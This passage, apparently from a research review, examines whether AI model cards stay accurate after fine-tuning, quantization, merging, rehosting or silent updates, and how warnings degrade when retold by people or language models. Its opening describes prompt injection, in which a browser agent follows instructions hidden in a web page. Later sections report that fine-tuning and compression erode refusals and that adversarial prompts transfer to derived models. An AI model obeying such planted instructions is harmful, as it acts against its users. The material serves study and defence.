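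An agent can have hazards that the model alone does not, so new information matters a great deal at this step. In a prompt injection attack, for example, somebody hides instructions in a web page and the agent follows them as if they came from its user. The damage depends on what the agent can do, such as read email or make payments, which the model's maker may not know. Staufer and colleagues found documented weaknesses of this kind in two of the five browser agents. One was Perplexity's Comet, which carries out a task without asking for further approval. Perplexity had published research on defending against prompt injection, but no safety evaluation of Comet itself.

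If nobody has tested an agent for a hazard like this, the gap in its documentation is a source error, and forwarding the model's system card would not fill it. Similarly, a chemical formulator whose ingredients react with each other still has to assess the mixture, even if the suppliers' data sheets are all correct.

Customers may also find it hard to tell which model's card applies. HubSpot's Breeze, which businesses use to build agents, relies on OpenAI's models and selects one automatically. A customer could find out who made the model but might not know which of OpenAI's cards to read. Nine of the 30 agents let customers choose between models from different companies, so the relevant warnings can change when a customer switches models.

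The index is almost a year old, and some companies have published more since, such as OpenAI's appendix on always-on agents. But better system cards will not reach everyone who deals with an agent. For 21 of the 30 agents, Staufer and colleagues found no documented practice of telling people by default that they were dealing with an AI system. Someone who gets an email from one of these agents may have no reason to look for a model card.

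## Tests of whether documentation stays true after a model is changed

Even an exact copy of the laboratory's model card can mislead customers if a firm has since fine-tuned the model, compressed it, merged it with another, or rented it out with new settings. The statements in the table are hypothetical.

| Change | What it alters | Statement that could become false |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | The model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) | "Refuses to recommend prescription drugs" |
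| Quantization | The precision of the weights | "Usually corrects stereotypes" |
| Merging | The weights, by combining those of several models | "Contains no patient records in its training data" |
| Hosting settings | Filters, randomness and default instructions | "Blocks requests for dangerous chemicals" |
| Added instructions or tools | What the model reads first and what it can do | "Cannot send messages or make payments" |
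| Silent update | Any of these, under the same name | Any of these |

To find out whether such statements still hold, researchers give a model the same test before and after a change.

### Fine-tuning on harmless data

Qi and colleagues (2023) showed that fine-tuning can weaken a model's safeguards even when the training data contain nothing harmful. *Unforgotten Safety* (2025) reports that Llama 2 and Mistral, two older open-weight models, complied with more harmful requests after training on school mathematics, sentiment classification and computer code. *RefusalGuard* (2026), which proposes a remedy, reports that ordinary fine-tuning on medical questions also weakened refusals in the newer Llama 3.1 8B.

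More recent comparisons have given mixed results. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four Llama and Qwen models on five harmless datasets and gave them 1,840 unsafe prompts at each stage. Harmful answers generally became more common during the first one or two passes through the training data, then less common. By the end, only the smallest model was more harmful on average than at the start. The two 8B models were about as harmful as before, and the 4B model was less harmful.

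Some of the apparent changes were measurement errors. Models trained to answer with a single letter did the same when asked something dangerous, and an automated judge rated many of these meaningless answers unsafe. Paramkusham (2026), in *Trustworthiness Costs of Domain Adaptation in Small Language Models*, found that a program that searched for phrases such as "I can't" missed refusals with a curly apostrophe. This inflated one model's rate of harmful compliance several-fold and made its safeguards appear to have collapsed.

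With the fault corrected, Paramkusham's results were modest. He fine-tuned three small models for healthcare, law and finance and gave them 200 harmful requests. Compliance rose by an average of 3.3 percentage points in the models that had safety training. The largest rise was 10.3 points, for Gemma 2 2B after healthcare training. The same model lost about six points on a test of common misconceptions after training for healthcare or finance, while Llama 3.2 1B gained about two points after training for law or finance. Mixing examples of safe answers into the training data did not help, and compliance rose by an average of 9.6 points.

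*Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (Nakao and Takemoto, 2026) compared 14 published medical models with their general-purpose counterparts. Each model controlled a simulated robot in a patient's room and received 270 harmful instructions, such as giving one patient another's medication. Seven of the medical models broke ethical rules less often than their counterparts, and the average difference of 3.4 percentage points could easily be due to chance. Results varied even within Google's MedGemma family of medical models, where the 4B version did worse than its counterpart and the 27B version did better.

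An average change in safety near zero doesn't mean that people can rely on the parent model's card. If half of the derived models become safer and half become less safe, the parent's test results may be wrong for all of them.

### Quantization

A firm that quantizes a model usually wants the same behaviour at a lower cost, so it may check only that the answers are still good. Kadadekar (2026) tested whether that check is enough in *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, using six small models and 45 compressed versions of them. In ten versions, refusals of harmful requests fell by 11 to 68 points, while the quality score either improved or fell by no more than about two points. The largest fall in refusals was in a version of Llama 3.2 1B whose quality score rose by 8.5 points.

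The compression method mattered more than the advertised precision. Kadadekar's 4-bit versions in GGUF, a format popular for running models on personal computers, changed refusal rates by less than three points, as measured by an AI judge. The 4-bit versions made with two other methods, AWQ and GPTQ, changed the rates by as much as 57 and 51 points. A customer can therefore tell little from a "4-bit" label about whether the original safety results still apply.

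*QuantiBias* (Ferrara, 2026) found a clearer threshold in current, larger models. It measured how often compressed versions of Qwen3.6-27B and Gemma-4-31B challenged, corrected or declined a stereotype when asked to continue an article that opened with one. The rate stayed within five points of the uncompressed model's rate down to about four bits per weight, but fell by 25 to 54 points at 2.8 bits and below. The most compressed Qwen versions often only repeated the opening, whereas Gemma at 2.2 bits kept writing and endorsed the stereotype more often. The size of Gemma's decline is uncertain, because one AI judge's ratings showed a drop of 28 points and another's showed 10.

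Ferrara also measured the files and found that two versions labelled "3-bit" stored 4.0 and 4.3 bits per weight, so two firms could publish the same label for models on opposite sides of the threshold. He notes that developers run their release tests on the full-precision model, so many users download a version that nobody has tested.

An average can hide smaller changes. Rath and Maliakkal (2026), in *Quantization Undoes Alignment*, asked three models 12,148 questions about people, five times each. The correct answer was always "unknown". Among the questions for which the original model never chose the stereotyped answer, 6 to 21 per cent received at least one stereotyped answer at 3-bit precision, 2 to 6 per cent at 4-bit, and below 1 per cent at 8-bit. The low rate at 8-bit suggests that chance explains little of the rise at lower precision.

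They argue that standard quality measures miss these changes. In their summary, they report that perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, rose by less than 3 per cent at 4-bit for all three models. Their detailed results show increases of 2.8 to 10.5 per cent, so a careful firm might have noticed a problem in one of the models. However, Mistral 7B had the smallest increase in perplexity and the most new stereotyped answers, which supports their argument better than the summary does.

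Quantization does not always make a model less cautious. *Silent Alarm* (2026) cites earlier work in which compression sometimes strengthened refusals and moderate 4-bit compression preserved or improved trustworthiness. The refusal rate documented for the original model would still be wrong for a compressed model that refused more often.

### Merged models and chemical mixtures

Formulators of chemicals can often calculate the hazards of a mixture. For acute toxicity, the United Nations system allows them to estimate the toxic dose of a mixture from the doses for its ingredients:

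100 ÷ T(mixture) = C₁ ÷ T₁ + C₂ ÷ T₂ + …

Each C is an ingredient's percentage of the mixture. Each T is the estimated dose that would kill half of a group of test animals, in milligrams per kilogram of body weight, so a lower T means a more toxic substance. If a cleaning fluid contains 20 per cent of an ingredient with a T of 200 and is otherwise harmless, the fluid's T is 1,000 (100 ÷ (20 ÷ 200)). The warning therefore changes from "toxic if swallowed" for the ingredient to "harmful if swallowed" for the fluid. The formula assumes that the ingredients do not strengthen each other's effects. For cancer and some other hazards, formulators use concentration thresholds instead.

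A similar formula failed to predict how merged models with safety training behaved in Paramkusham's test, even though developers make merged models by adding and averaging weights. He merged each specialised model with an adapter trained on safe answers, added at half strength, and the arithmetic was accurate to within one part in three million. If behaviour combined as toxicity does, the merged models should have refused more harmful requests than the specialised ones. Instead, compliance rose by an average of 1.3 points in the models with safety training, and Gemma lost a further four points on the misconceptions test.

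The procedure is also easy to get wrong. An earlier version of Paramkusham's study combined the numbers incorrectly, giving the safety adapter a quarter of its full strength instead of half. A developer who made this mistake could publish the intended recipe in good faith, and customers could not tell that the model did not match it.

Developers currently have no reliable rule for merged models. One study of three small models doesn't prove that such a rule is impossible, but the results for fine-tuning and quantization suggest that it would be hard to find. Their effects depend on the model, the data and the method, and sometimes differ in direction. Developers therefore have to test a model again after changing it, whereas a formulator can update a data sheet by calculation.

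### Added instructions and tools

A model's behaviour can change even if its weights don't. Application firms usually write a system prompt, which is a set of instructions that the model reads before each conversation. Nakao and Takemoto added three sentences urging responsible behaviour to the prompts of 17 models that had responded unsafely to more than 80 per cent of harmful instructions. The models' average rate of unsafe responses fell from 90.1 to 84.6 per cent. But the smaller MedGemma model's refusal rate for harmless instructions rose from 7 to 96 per cent. A hospital that added these sentences as a precaution to a robot running MedGemma would have made the robot almost useless, even though the model card still described the weights accurately.

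These instructions can also change by accident or without permission. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, recount three incidents in 2025 in which a modified system prompt for xAI's model Grok reached users of the social network X. xAI blamed two of them on rogue employees and the third on a faulty update.

Tools increase the damage a mistake can do, whether an agent controls a robot, reads email or makes payments. Nakao and Takemoto tested 72 models that could use 11 robot skills, and on average the models broke ethical rules in response to 54 per cent of the harmful instructions. This shows that combining the models with these tools is dangerous. It does not show how much of the danger comes from the tools, because the models were not also tested on the same instructions without the robot.

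### Whether hosts deliver the model they name

Customers who rent a model from a hosting service choose it by name and receive only its answers. The name is a claim by the host, as *Ventor-QTest* (2026) points out, and comes with no technical proof. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, devised a way to check it by comparing the host's answers with those of the original weights. In simplified form, their measure of the distance between two collections of answers, A and B, is

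D = S(A, A) + S(B, B) − 2 × S(A, B)

S is the average number of positions at which two answers to the same prompt have the same character. If both collections come from the same model, answers from A resemble answers from B as much as answers from A resemble one another, and D is close to zero.

Gao and colleagues applied the test in summer 2024 to 31 endpoints (individual models offered by particular hosts), covering four Llama models and nine hosts. They flagged an endpoint only if it differed from Meta's weights at both full and 16-bit precision, and 11 of the 31 did. They set the false-alarm rate at 1 per cent and would have expected fewer than one false flag, so chance is unlikely to explain the result. Every Perplexity endpoint failed, while all those of Azure, Deepinfra and Together AI passed. The paper discloses that Liang is a co-founder of Together AI.

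Some of the differences were large. On one task, Perplexity's version of Llama 3 8B differed from Meta's original about as much as OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo did. Only two of the nine hosts disclosed any technique that could alter the answers.

Later studies suggest that the 11 failures may not all be cases of deception. *API-TAIL* (2026), which tested 26 honest endpoints for two current models, reports that honest hosts run the same model with different levels of randomness, repetition penalties and default instructions. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) and *CertClaim* (2026) likewise warn that a change of settings can look like a change of model when a test uses only one reference configuration. In a small audit of hosts serving Llama 3.1 8B, *DiFR* (2025) found that they diverged from the original by very different amounts, which could have been due to heavy quantization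 or something as innocent as a different way of formatting the conversation. Gao and colleagues fixed the level of randomness in their requests but could not control everything else.

A host's honesty matters less to the father asking about his daughter's fever than it does in a dispute over money. The laboratory tested the model under its own settings, and an honest host's different settings can still make those results wrong. None of these tests directly measures whether the laboratory's results still hold. They detect differences in text, which may occur without any change in how often the model invents a dose.

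*Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) documents several differences between hosts that clearly affect safety. Microsoft's Azure service applies content filters by default that OpenAI does not apply when it sells the same models directly. Together AI discloses the precision at which it runs OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, but Groq, which hosts the same model, does not. Of seven hosts, only Together AI disclosed precision for each model. Amazon listed Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku for 143 days after Anthropic had retired it from its own service.

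### Changes under an unchanged name

A provider can also replace or adjust a model without changing its name. From May 2024, the name "deepseek-chat" referred to a succession of models, with ten documented releases in 19 months. DeepSeek announced these in its release notes, but a program using the name would have switched models automatically, whether or not the programmer had read the notes.

Abraham and Bucknall use "silent update" only for changes that the provider does not disclose. They examined nine developers that sell access to their own models and found that eight kept a public log of changes, but only two flagged changes relevant to safety. Seven published numerical safety results, but none let outsiders verify that the model they were using was the one described in the safety document. For example, OpenAI's system card for GPT-5 refers to "gpt-5-main", while the service offers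 dated versions that the card does not mention.

Anthropic came closest. Its newer model names refer to fixed versions, and it confirms in the Claude Opus 4.7 card that it ran its evaluations on the final version. However, some of the card's results for dangerous capabilities are the highest across several internal versions, including some without safeguards. One person scored the providers and a colleague audited the evidence, so a few scores may be debatable. The lack of a public check doesn't mean that any provider serves the wrong model. Such a check is technically possible, since the host Replicate identifies each version by a code computed from its contents, and any change to the contents changes the code.

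Chauvin and colleagues sent the single letter "x" to 189 endpoints every hour for more than four months to find out how often hosted models change. They recorded the probabilities each model gave to possible first words or word fragments of its answer, because even slight changes to the weights shift these probabilities. The method costs about 14 cents a year per endpoint at one OpenAI model's prices. They found 37 suspected changes, about 0.86 per endpoint per year.

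Thirty-four of the 37 changes involved open-weight models, which users might expect to be more stable. This is partly because most of the endpoints served such models. If the OpenAI, xAI and Azure endpoints all served closed models and the rest served open ones, the rates were about 0.3 changes a year for closed models and 1.1 for open ones. That gap is still considerable, but it is based on only three changes to closed models.

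Chauvin and colleagues could not tell whether a change came from a new model or from new hardware or software, and one appears to have been a superficial change in how the system splits text into pieces. They asked four providers about earlier suspected changes. Two did not reply and two declined to give details, though one of those two, Nebius, said it makes changes regularly. The method works only where a service reveals the probabilities, as 23 per cent of reachable endpoints on a large gateway did. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) describes a cheap alternative that needs only the answers, and reports a test of it on 131 endpoints from 34 providers.

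An application firm can use an alarm of this kind to decide when to repeat its safety tests. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) proposes that firms write down how a model must behave in their product, test every update against those rules and block any that fail. This works best when the provider lets customers stay on the old version in the meantime. Contracts may hinder this testing, because six of the nine developers that Abraham and Bucknall examined have terms that restrict benchmarking or could be read as restricting it.

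### What passes from parent to derived model

The parent model's documents still have some value, because many weaknesses survive fine-tuning. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (Ogawa, Yamabe and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment by Tan and colleagues (2025) on adversarial prompts, which are inputs designed to make a model misbehave. Prompts developed against a parent worked better on its fine-tuned descendants than prompts developed against unrelated models did. A laboratory's warning that its model is vulnerable to manipulation is a good reason to test the derived model for the same weakness.

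Ogawa and colleagues found that traces of a model's training examples also persist in models derived from it. They used these traces to identify the parents of models in 25 small family trees, and were right 74 per cent of the time when they had the training examples, compared with 17 per cent or less for random guesses. So a warning about private or copyrighted text in the parent's training data probably still applies to the derived model.

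Inheritance is only partial, however. *Attesting Model Lineage by Consisted Knowledge Evolution with Fine-Tuning Trajectory* (Shang, Li and colleagues, 2026) starts from the premise that a fine-tuned model keeps some of its parent's knowledge and loses or alters the rest. The researchers used this pattern to verify parentage among image classifiers, image generators and language models. Unsafe file formats also tend to persist, as they did in most of the models derived from the flagged sentiment classifier.

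Refusing and answering "unknown" are among the least dependable behaviours when a model is changed. Developers usually teach both late in training, on top of what the model has learned from text. In Rath and Maliakkal's tests, the share of "unknown" answers fell from 76 per cent at full precision to 63 per cent at 3-bit precision.

A fine-tuner has reason to treat warnings and assurances differently. If the laboratory warns that its model invents drug doses for small children, the fine-tuner can pass the warning on before testing anything. If the warning is out of date, it leads to some unnecessary caution. An assurance that the model refuses to recommend prescription drugs is riskier to copy, because a customer may rely on it and leave out a safeguard.

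The fine-tuner needs to run the laboratory's refusal test on the new model before repeating the laboratory's assurance, and the hosting service needs to run it again after quantizing the model. *Safety Direction Adapter* describes firms that must decide whether to use, block or repair a fine-tuned model without knowing exactly how its supplier made it. These firms can still test the model's behaviour, but they need the laboratory's prompts and scoring method to compare the result with the original model card. Few laboratories publish these.

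## Experiments on warnings passed along a chain

When a firm writes its own safety document instead of forwarding the one it received, it has to retell the warnings. Researchers use transmission chains to study what is lost in retelling. As in the game of telephone, one participant reads a text and retells it to a second, who retells that version to a third, and so on. The researcher records every version and counts what remains of the original, and so can see where each error entered. The psychologist Frederic Bartlett pioneered the design in the 1930s with a Native American story, which his British participants gradually altered to suit their own culture.

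### Retelling the risks of triclosan

Moussaïd, Brighton and Gaissmaier (2015), in *The amplification of risk in experimental diffusion chains*, used the design to study warnings about triclosan, a common but controversial antibacterial chemical. They ran 15 chains of 7 to 12 people and analysed up to the first ten people in each. The first person spent 18 minutes reading six media articles about triclosan's benefits and suspected harms, then discussed the chemical with the second person for as long as they liked. The second person, who had not seen the articles, then talked to the third.

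The researchers identified 61 units of information in the conversations, such as a claim about cancer in mice. In one typical chain, the first person mentioned 30 units and the second passed on 13 of them. Only three of the 30 reached the end, all distorted. People further along added seven new units, two of which also reached the end.

Across all the chains, losses were heaviest in the first two retellings. After that, each unit had about a one in five chance of disappearing at each step. The chains also grew less alike. On average, 53 per cent of the units in one chain's first conversation were missing from another's, and by the tenth conversation this rose to 87 per cent.

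Negative statements lasted longer than positive ones. The curves that Moussaïd and colleagues fitted to their data imply that about 24 per cent of the negative statements remained by the tenth person, compared with 11 per cent of the positive ones. People also shifted the message towards their own views. Those who considered triclosan dangerous tended to drop the reassuring statements and amplify the alarming ones, while less worried people tended to do the opposite. The correlation between people's views and how they changed the message was weak (0.25), and participants gave their opinions only after the conversations, so what they had just said may have influenced those opinions.

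People in the chain therefore passed on the alarm better than the facts behind it. This is a poor outcome for hazard communication, because a worker who hears only that a product is dangerous doesn't know which gloves to wear.

### Showing people the original again

Jagiello and Hills (2018), in *Bad News Has Wings*, tested something close to forwarding the original document. They had 14 chains of eight people pass along written messages, half about nuclear energy and half about food additives. The first person in each chain read four articles with equal numbers of positive and negative statements. After the fifth person, each chain split into two branches. In one, the sixth person received only the fifth person's message. In the other, the sixth person also received the original articles.

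People who saw the articles distorted 20 per cent of the statements, compared with 61 per cent for those who saw only the message. But the articles did not restore the original balance. In the nuclear chains, the sixth person's message was significantly more negative than the first person's, with or without the articles. With only seven chains per topic, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate improvement in balance, but it still detected the large effect on accuracy, which matters more than balance for a safety document.

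*Acute Stress Reduces the Social Amplification of Risk Perception* (Popovic, Bentele and colleagues, 2020) describes a later experiment on triclosan, which recruited 146 participants and analysed the results of 141. To induce stress, the researchers had about half of them give a speech and do mental arithmetic in front of an audience. Everyone then read articles about triclosan and wrote a message informing another person. Negative statements made up 36 per cent of the articles, 37 per cent of the stressed group's messages and 43 per cent of the control group's, so the stressed participants reproduced the original balance more closely.

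They also took the warning less seriously. Their concern rose by 11 points on a 100-point scale after reading the articles, compared with 23 points in the control group. But participants who reported feeling more stressed tended to write more alarming messages, which makes it hard to draw advice for busy compliance departments. The experiment covered only one step, so the difference might grow or shrink along a chain.

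People don't always pass on bad news more readily than good news. In network games where players could send each other only "safe" or "danger" signals, *Collective communication and behaviour in response to uncertain 'Danger' in network experiments* found that false reassurances spread faster than true warnings. In a similar game with several rounds, *Individual and collective learning in groups facing danger* found that false reassurances spread further in the first round, but true warnings spread further in later rounds. Firms may also behave differently from the volunteers in the triclosan chains, who had nothing to sell. An application firm may have a commercial reason to leave out the statements that those volunteers preserved.

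### A hundred language models in a row

Firms can now ask a language model to summarise or draft safety documents, so chains of models are at least as relevant as chains of people. For *Lost Before Translation* (2026), Ghafouri and Ferrara passed texts through 100 successive copies of Google's Gemini 3.0 Flash, repeating every chain 100 times. Each copy received only the previous copy's message and an instruction to share the important parts with the next AI agent.

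One text was an invented 195-word news article about a plan to renovate libraries, containing 26 marked items of information. On average, 8.8 of these items (34 per cent) survived, and the text shrank to about 50 words. Most of the loss occurred in the first 20 steps.

| Kind of information | Items in the article | Share surviving 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Place name | 1 | 100% |
| Organisation | 1 | 50% |
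| Sum of money and quantities | 4 | 50% or more |
| Dates | 4 | 35% |
| Vote count | 1 | 30% |
| People's names | 3 | 25–50% |
| Percentages, claims, quotations, hedges and durations | 12 | Below 25% |

Hedges, such as a remark that the budget was "likely to increase", had a half-life of one step. A warning that a model sometimes invents drug doses for small children depends on such qualifications. Dropping "sometimes" exaggerates the problem, and if "for small children" is also lost, a fine-tuner no longer knows what to test. The ranking in the table is only a rough guide because it comes from a single article with one place name and two hedges.

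A chain of models can make tentative texts sound more confident and overconfident ones less so. Ghafouri and Ferrara also wrote ten versions of a short text about artificial sweeteners, from very tentative to absolutely certain, and scored their assertiveness from 0 to 10. The versions started between 2.4 and 7.2, and all were close to 4.4 by the end of the chain. A chain could therefore keep a cancer warning but describe a known carcinogen as a suspected one, which the BlueGreen Alliance's auditors counted as an error.

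In texts with four competing arguments about housing or a campus speaker, the less persuasive arguments lost more of their content than the persuasive ones. For example, an environmental argument for building apartments kept 34 per cent of its key terms when it was passed on alone, but only 14 per cent when it was passed on with three others. If the same is true of warnings, an unusual hazard is less likely to survive in a 300-page system card than in a short note.

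About 200 people then read either an original text or one that had been through the chain. Those who read the original library article answered 81 per cent of factual questions correctly, and those who read the later version answered 42 per cent correctly. Readers also found the later version less informative. With the sweetener texts, however, they found the later versions more credible and more convincing, whether the original had been tentative or assertive. A reader who doesn't know which facts are missing may therefore trust a retold warning more than the original.

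The 42 per cent figure depends on which final text the readers saw. Most percentages disappeared in the chains, but 88 per cent of these readers correctly gave the share of residents who supported the plan, so the text they read was not typical in that respect. The study also used only one model and one instruction, and asking for "the important parts" invited the model to leave things out.

### How much the instruction matters

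*When LLMs Play the Telephone Game* (Perez, Kovač and colleagues, 2024) is one of two earlier studies that varied the instruction. It ran chains of 50 steps with several older models, which were told to rephrase a text without changing its meaning, take inspiration from it, or continue it. More open-ended instructions made different texts converge more strongly. The study measured toxicity, positivity, reading difficulty and length rather than facts, so it provides little evidence about whether a warning survives. But texts after many steps often differed significantly from texts after one, so checking a single summary is not enough to predict how a longer chain will change a text.

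In *LLM as a Broken Telephone*, Mohamed, Geng and colleagues (2025) did measure whether facts survived. They had small models translate English texts into another language and back 100 times. One news item began with a lorry driver being fined because his load of slabs had fallen onto a passing car. In the version produced after 100 rounds through Thai, a small car received $50,000 in compensation after colliding with a rock, which caused an explosion. Translation through French did much less damage. Chemical suppliers also have to translate their data sheets, but they normally do it once, and current models are far better than the ones tested.

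In a test on 30 news articles, the model preserved more facts when the researchers told it not to add, omit or modify any details. Lowering the temperature, which controls how random a model's answers are, had a similar benefit. At a temperature close to zero, accuracy fell slightly in the first two rounds and then held steady. This result suggests that a firm can keep distortion small, even though Mohamed and colleagues call it unavoidable.

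The instruction can also make a model look more reliable than it is. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2026), a critical review of experiments with simulated societies, reran an earlier study in which 15 agents passed on a message. The original researchers had told the agents to relay it "as accurately as possible". When the reviewers removed this phrase, the message drifted significantly faster. They conclude that the high fidelity in the earlier study came from the prompt, not from the models' own tendencies.

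There was also no significant difference between agents without the phrase and agents told to be as inaccurate as possible. The two groups may still have differed, because the result was close to significant (p = 0.079) and the estimated gap was larger than the one between agents without the phrase and agents told to be accurate, if the two coefficients are on the same scale. The measure was also crude for safety purposes. It scored how similar two messages were in overall meaning, and such a score may barely change when first-aid advice loses the word "not".

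The accuracy instruction is a flaw for researchers studying how people spread rumours, but it is an easy precaution for a firm that uses a model to rewrite a model card. The criticism still matters to the firm's customers, because they usually can't see the prompt and have no reason to assume that the firm asked for accuracy. Good results from a chain instructed to be accurate don't apply to a firm that only asked for something short.

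### Summaries written from the original

Better instructions cannot restore information that the writer never received. Liu (2026), in *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood*, tested six models on 56 small text games with hidden rules. In one version, eight agents each played one round and left the next a note of at most 300 characters, based on the previous note and that round. In another, the writer could also read the full record of earlier rounds, but the note was no longer.

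Every model learned less in the chain of notes than a single agent that played all eight rounds and remembered them. Access to the full record recovered 70 per cent of this loss for GPT-6.1 Sol and 82 per cent for GPT-6 Astra, measured on the ten games where each model had lost most. It recovered 40 per cent for a weaker model. Asking GPT-6.1 Sol to revise the inherited note, or to list what it had confirmed and ruled out, made little difference.

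This is compatible with the benefit that Mohamed and colleagues found from tighter instructions. Their models had the whole text and only needed to preserve it, whereas Liu's agents had to work out rules from evidence that earlier writers had discarded. A fine-tuner who summarises the laboratory's card is in a position more like that of Mohamed's models, while an application firm that receives only the fine-tuner's summary is in one more like that of Liu's agents.

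Liu also followed individual facts from note to note. With GPT-6.1 Sol, a correct fact was still correct in the next note 89 per cent of the time. A missing fact appeared in the next note only 14 per cent of the time. When a fact was wrong, the next writer corrected it in 16 per cent of cases and repeated it in 60 per cent. The chains preserved correct facts fairly well but were bad at restoring missing ones and correcting errors. Errors persisted much as they did when registrants copied their own faulty safety reports into data sheets.

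### The missing test on safety documents

The participants and models in these experiments retold news articles, short arguments and notes about games, not model cards or safety data sheets. Liu's table of the closest earlier studies includes handovers of programming tasks and of users' instructions, but no safety documents. The fixed headings in such documents might preserve a warning better than ordinary prose, since a writer who has to fill in a section on limitations is less likely to forget them.

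Firms can also forward the original file or link to it, which most of these experiments did not allow. The survival rates from the chains therefore apply only where someone writes a new text and the reader has no access to the original. Even then, few warnings will pass through 100 writers, so the losses in the first few steps matter most.

A fairly simple experiment could directly test whether warnings survive rewriting. Researchers could put 20 specific warnings into a model card, ask developers to write a card for a fine-tuned version, and give each new card to an application firm to rewrite again. Half of the firms would also receive the original card. Researchers could then count the warnings lost at each stage and compare the two groups of firms to see how many more survive when firms also have the original.

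## Surveys and interviews with the people who write and receive the documents

Experiments can show how a warning changes when people retell it, but researchers have to ask the people involved to learn why a real firm leaves a warning out or whether anyone reads what arrives. But people may give a more respectable reason than the true one, and recipients can't report that a warning was lost if they never knew it existed.

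### Why writers leave hazards out

For *Navigating Uncertainties* (2025), Tang, Li and colleagues interviewed 17 developers who had documented generative AI models on open platforms such as Hugging Face. Several doubted that anybody wanted hazard information. One had documented ethical issues extensively but never received feedback on the section about bias and limitations. Another said people approved of such a section but "don't find it necessary". A third, who fine-tunes models for creative writing, said users often skip the documentation and ask for advice on the chat service Discord. This can help the person who asks, but the answer won't reach the customers of a firm that later builds on the model.

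Some hazards were missing because the developer had not measured them. One developer tested an image-and-text model for bias about faces, using a standard benchmark that was easy to add to his code. He did not test for hallucination because he rarely saw companies use benchmarks for it. A fine-tuner who thought the same way could leave out a warning about invented drug doses without meaning to hide anything.

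Other omissions were deliberate. One developer asked "why would anyone want to share their weaknesses", and another, at a startup, admitted to limiting what he reported about bias. Some gave few details of their training data because it included copyrighted material or because a competitor could use it. These legal and competitive worries explain missing data descriptions better than missing warnings, because a developer can warn that a model invents doses without revealing its training data.

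The developers were also unsure who should document bias and the risks of particular uses. Tang and colleagues found that some assigned the responsibility to the maker of the original model and others to the firm that deploys it. In the drug-dose example, the fine-tuner could assume that the laboratory had covered invented doses and that the application firm would test for them, while the laboratory and the firm could each assume that the fine-tuner would handle the problem.

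Seventeen interviews can reveal motives but not how common they are. *When Model Release Meets Model Reuse* (Ajibode, Ben Sghaier and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 50 producers, who publish language models on Hugging Face, and 95 consumers, who use such models in software on GitHub. Only 22 per cent of producers said they fully documented more than 80 per cent of their models. The table shows how many always or often met each obstacle.

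| Obstacle to complete documentation | Producers |
|---|---|
| Time pressure | 64% |
| Technical complexity | 38% |
| No clear standard for what to include | 28% |
| Little demand for details | 28% |
| Uncertainty about what is safe to disclose | 18% |
| Competitive concerns | 13% |
| Details of the base model are proprietary | 10% |

Respondents may cite lack of time more often than competition partly because it is easier to admit to. Writing a card need not take long. In an experiment described in *What's documented in AI?*, researchers wrote detailed cards for 42 popular models in about 40 minutes each. But they only had to describe the models. Testing whether a model invents drug doses takes much longer, and a developer who skips the tests has little to write in the card's limitations section.

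### AI FactSheets in US local government

Companies that sell to governments worry much more about competitors. Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues (2026), in *Disclosure or Marketing?*, studied the AI FactSheet, a form with 23 open-ended questions about how an AI product works, what data went into it and how well it performs. The GovAI Coalition, a network of US state and local governments, designed the form for officials to send to vendors before buying. The researchers analysed 39 completed forms and interviewed nine people from vendors and ten public officials.

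Two researchers scored the forms from 1 (little or no relevant information) to 3 (substantive information), using a rubric published by the Center for Democracy & Technology, an American advocacy group. Vendors did best at explaining the product's purpose and limits, where 16 of the 39 forms scored 3. On training data, 22 forms scored 1 and ten scored 2. One vendor wrote only that its model had learned from "tens of thousands of images".

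The answers about performance were no better. Twenty-one forms gave no results, though 18 of those mentioned a measure such as accuracy. Others gave a number that a buyer could not interpret, such as "90% response accuracy based on internal testing". No vendor reported a test on a public dataset, which another firm could have repeated.

The scores measure how much a vendor disclosed, not whether it was true, so a detailed but false answer could score 3. They probably overstate how much vendors across the market disclose, because these vendors chose to take part in a transparency scheme. But vendors have to submit a form to join the coalition, so some may have written the minimum.

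Many vendors treated the form as an advertisement. The coalition publishes completed forms in a searchable registry, and one vendor wanted to "maximize the eyeballs" on its entry. Another answered a question about performance by reporting a "70 to 90 percent reduction in report-writing time". Buyers may well want to know that, but it doesn't show how often the reports are wrong. Some officials encouraged this approach. A finance specialist in a city government told the researchers that the technical details didn't matter as long as the product solved the problem.

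Vendors also feared that competitors would obtain their answers through public-records requests. One said the company would not describe its methods because "that's our edge". This fear is less common among producers on Hugging Face, perhaps because many of them give their models away.

Even willing vendors could not answer some of the questions, because many had built their products on other companies' models, such as GPT-4, and had no access to information about the original training data, its licences or the model's inner workings. Some used the form to say that they only integrate other companies' models. Relying on another company's model is a good reason to leave out training data but a weaker reason to leave out hazards, since OpenAI and other large laboratories publish system cards that a vendor could link to.

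Several people suggested adding a list of common models for vendors to choose from, since "everyone is using GPT". This small change would be useful because officials could then look up the model maker's own warnings.

### Whether an incomplete form can still help

Kuehnert and colleagues argue that the forms are still worth having because they start conversations between officials and vendors. One vendor wrote that poor results "totally depend on the use case". This is almost useless as a warning, but it gives an official a reason to describe the intended use and ask what could go wrong. One official recalled that a vendor answered as well as it could because it trusted the city not to use the answers against it. Vendors who expect a long relationship may disclose more in later meetings than they would in a public document.

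The argument is plausible, and it fits what vendors said about competitors. But the evidence is accounts from people already active in the coalition, where the researchers were also volunteers. Nobody compared purchases made with and without a form, or counted the hazards that came up in follow-up meetings. A conversation also requires an official who knows what to ask, and both vendors and officials said agencies may lack the expertise to interpret technical answers.

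If nobody writes down what a vendor reveals in a meeting, the clerk who uses the product may also never hear it, and the next city may have to ask again. Kuehnert and colleagues suggest that governments share their experiences with each other, which would reduce the repeated questions. They also advise the coalition not to certify products based on the forms alone, but to combine the forms with independent audits, trials and tests.

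### Where people look and how far back they go

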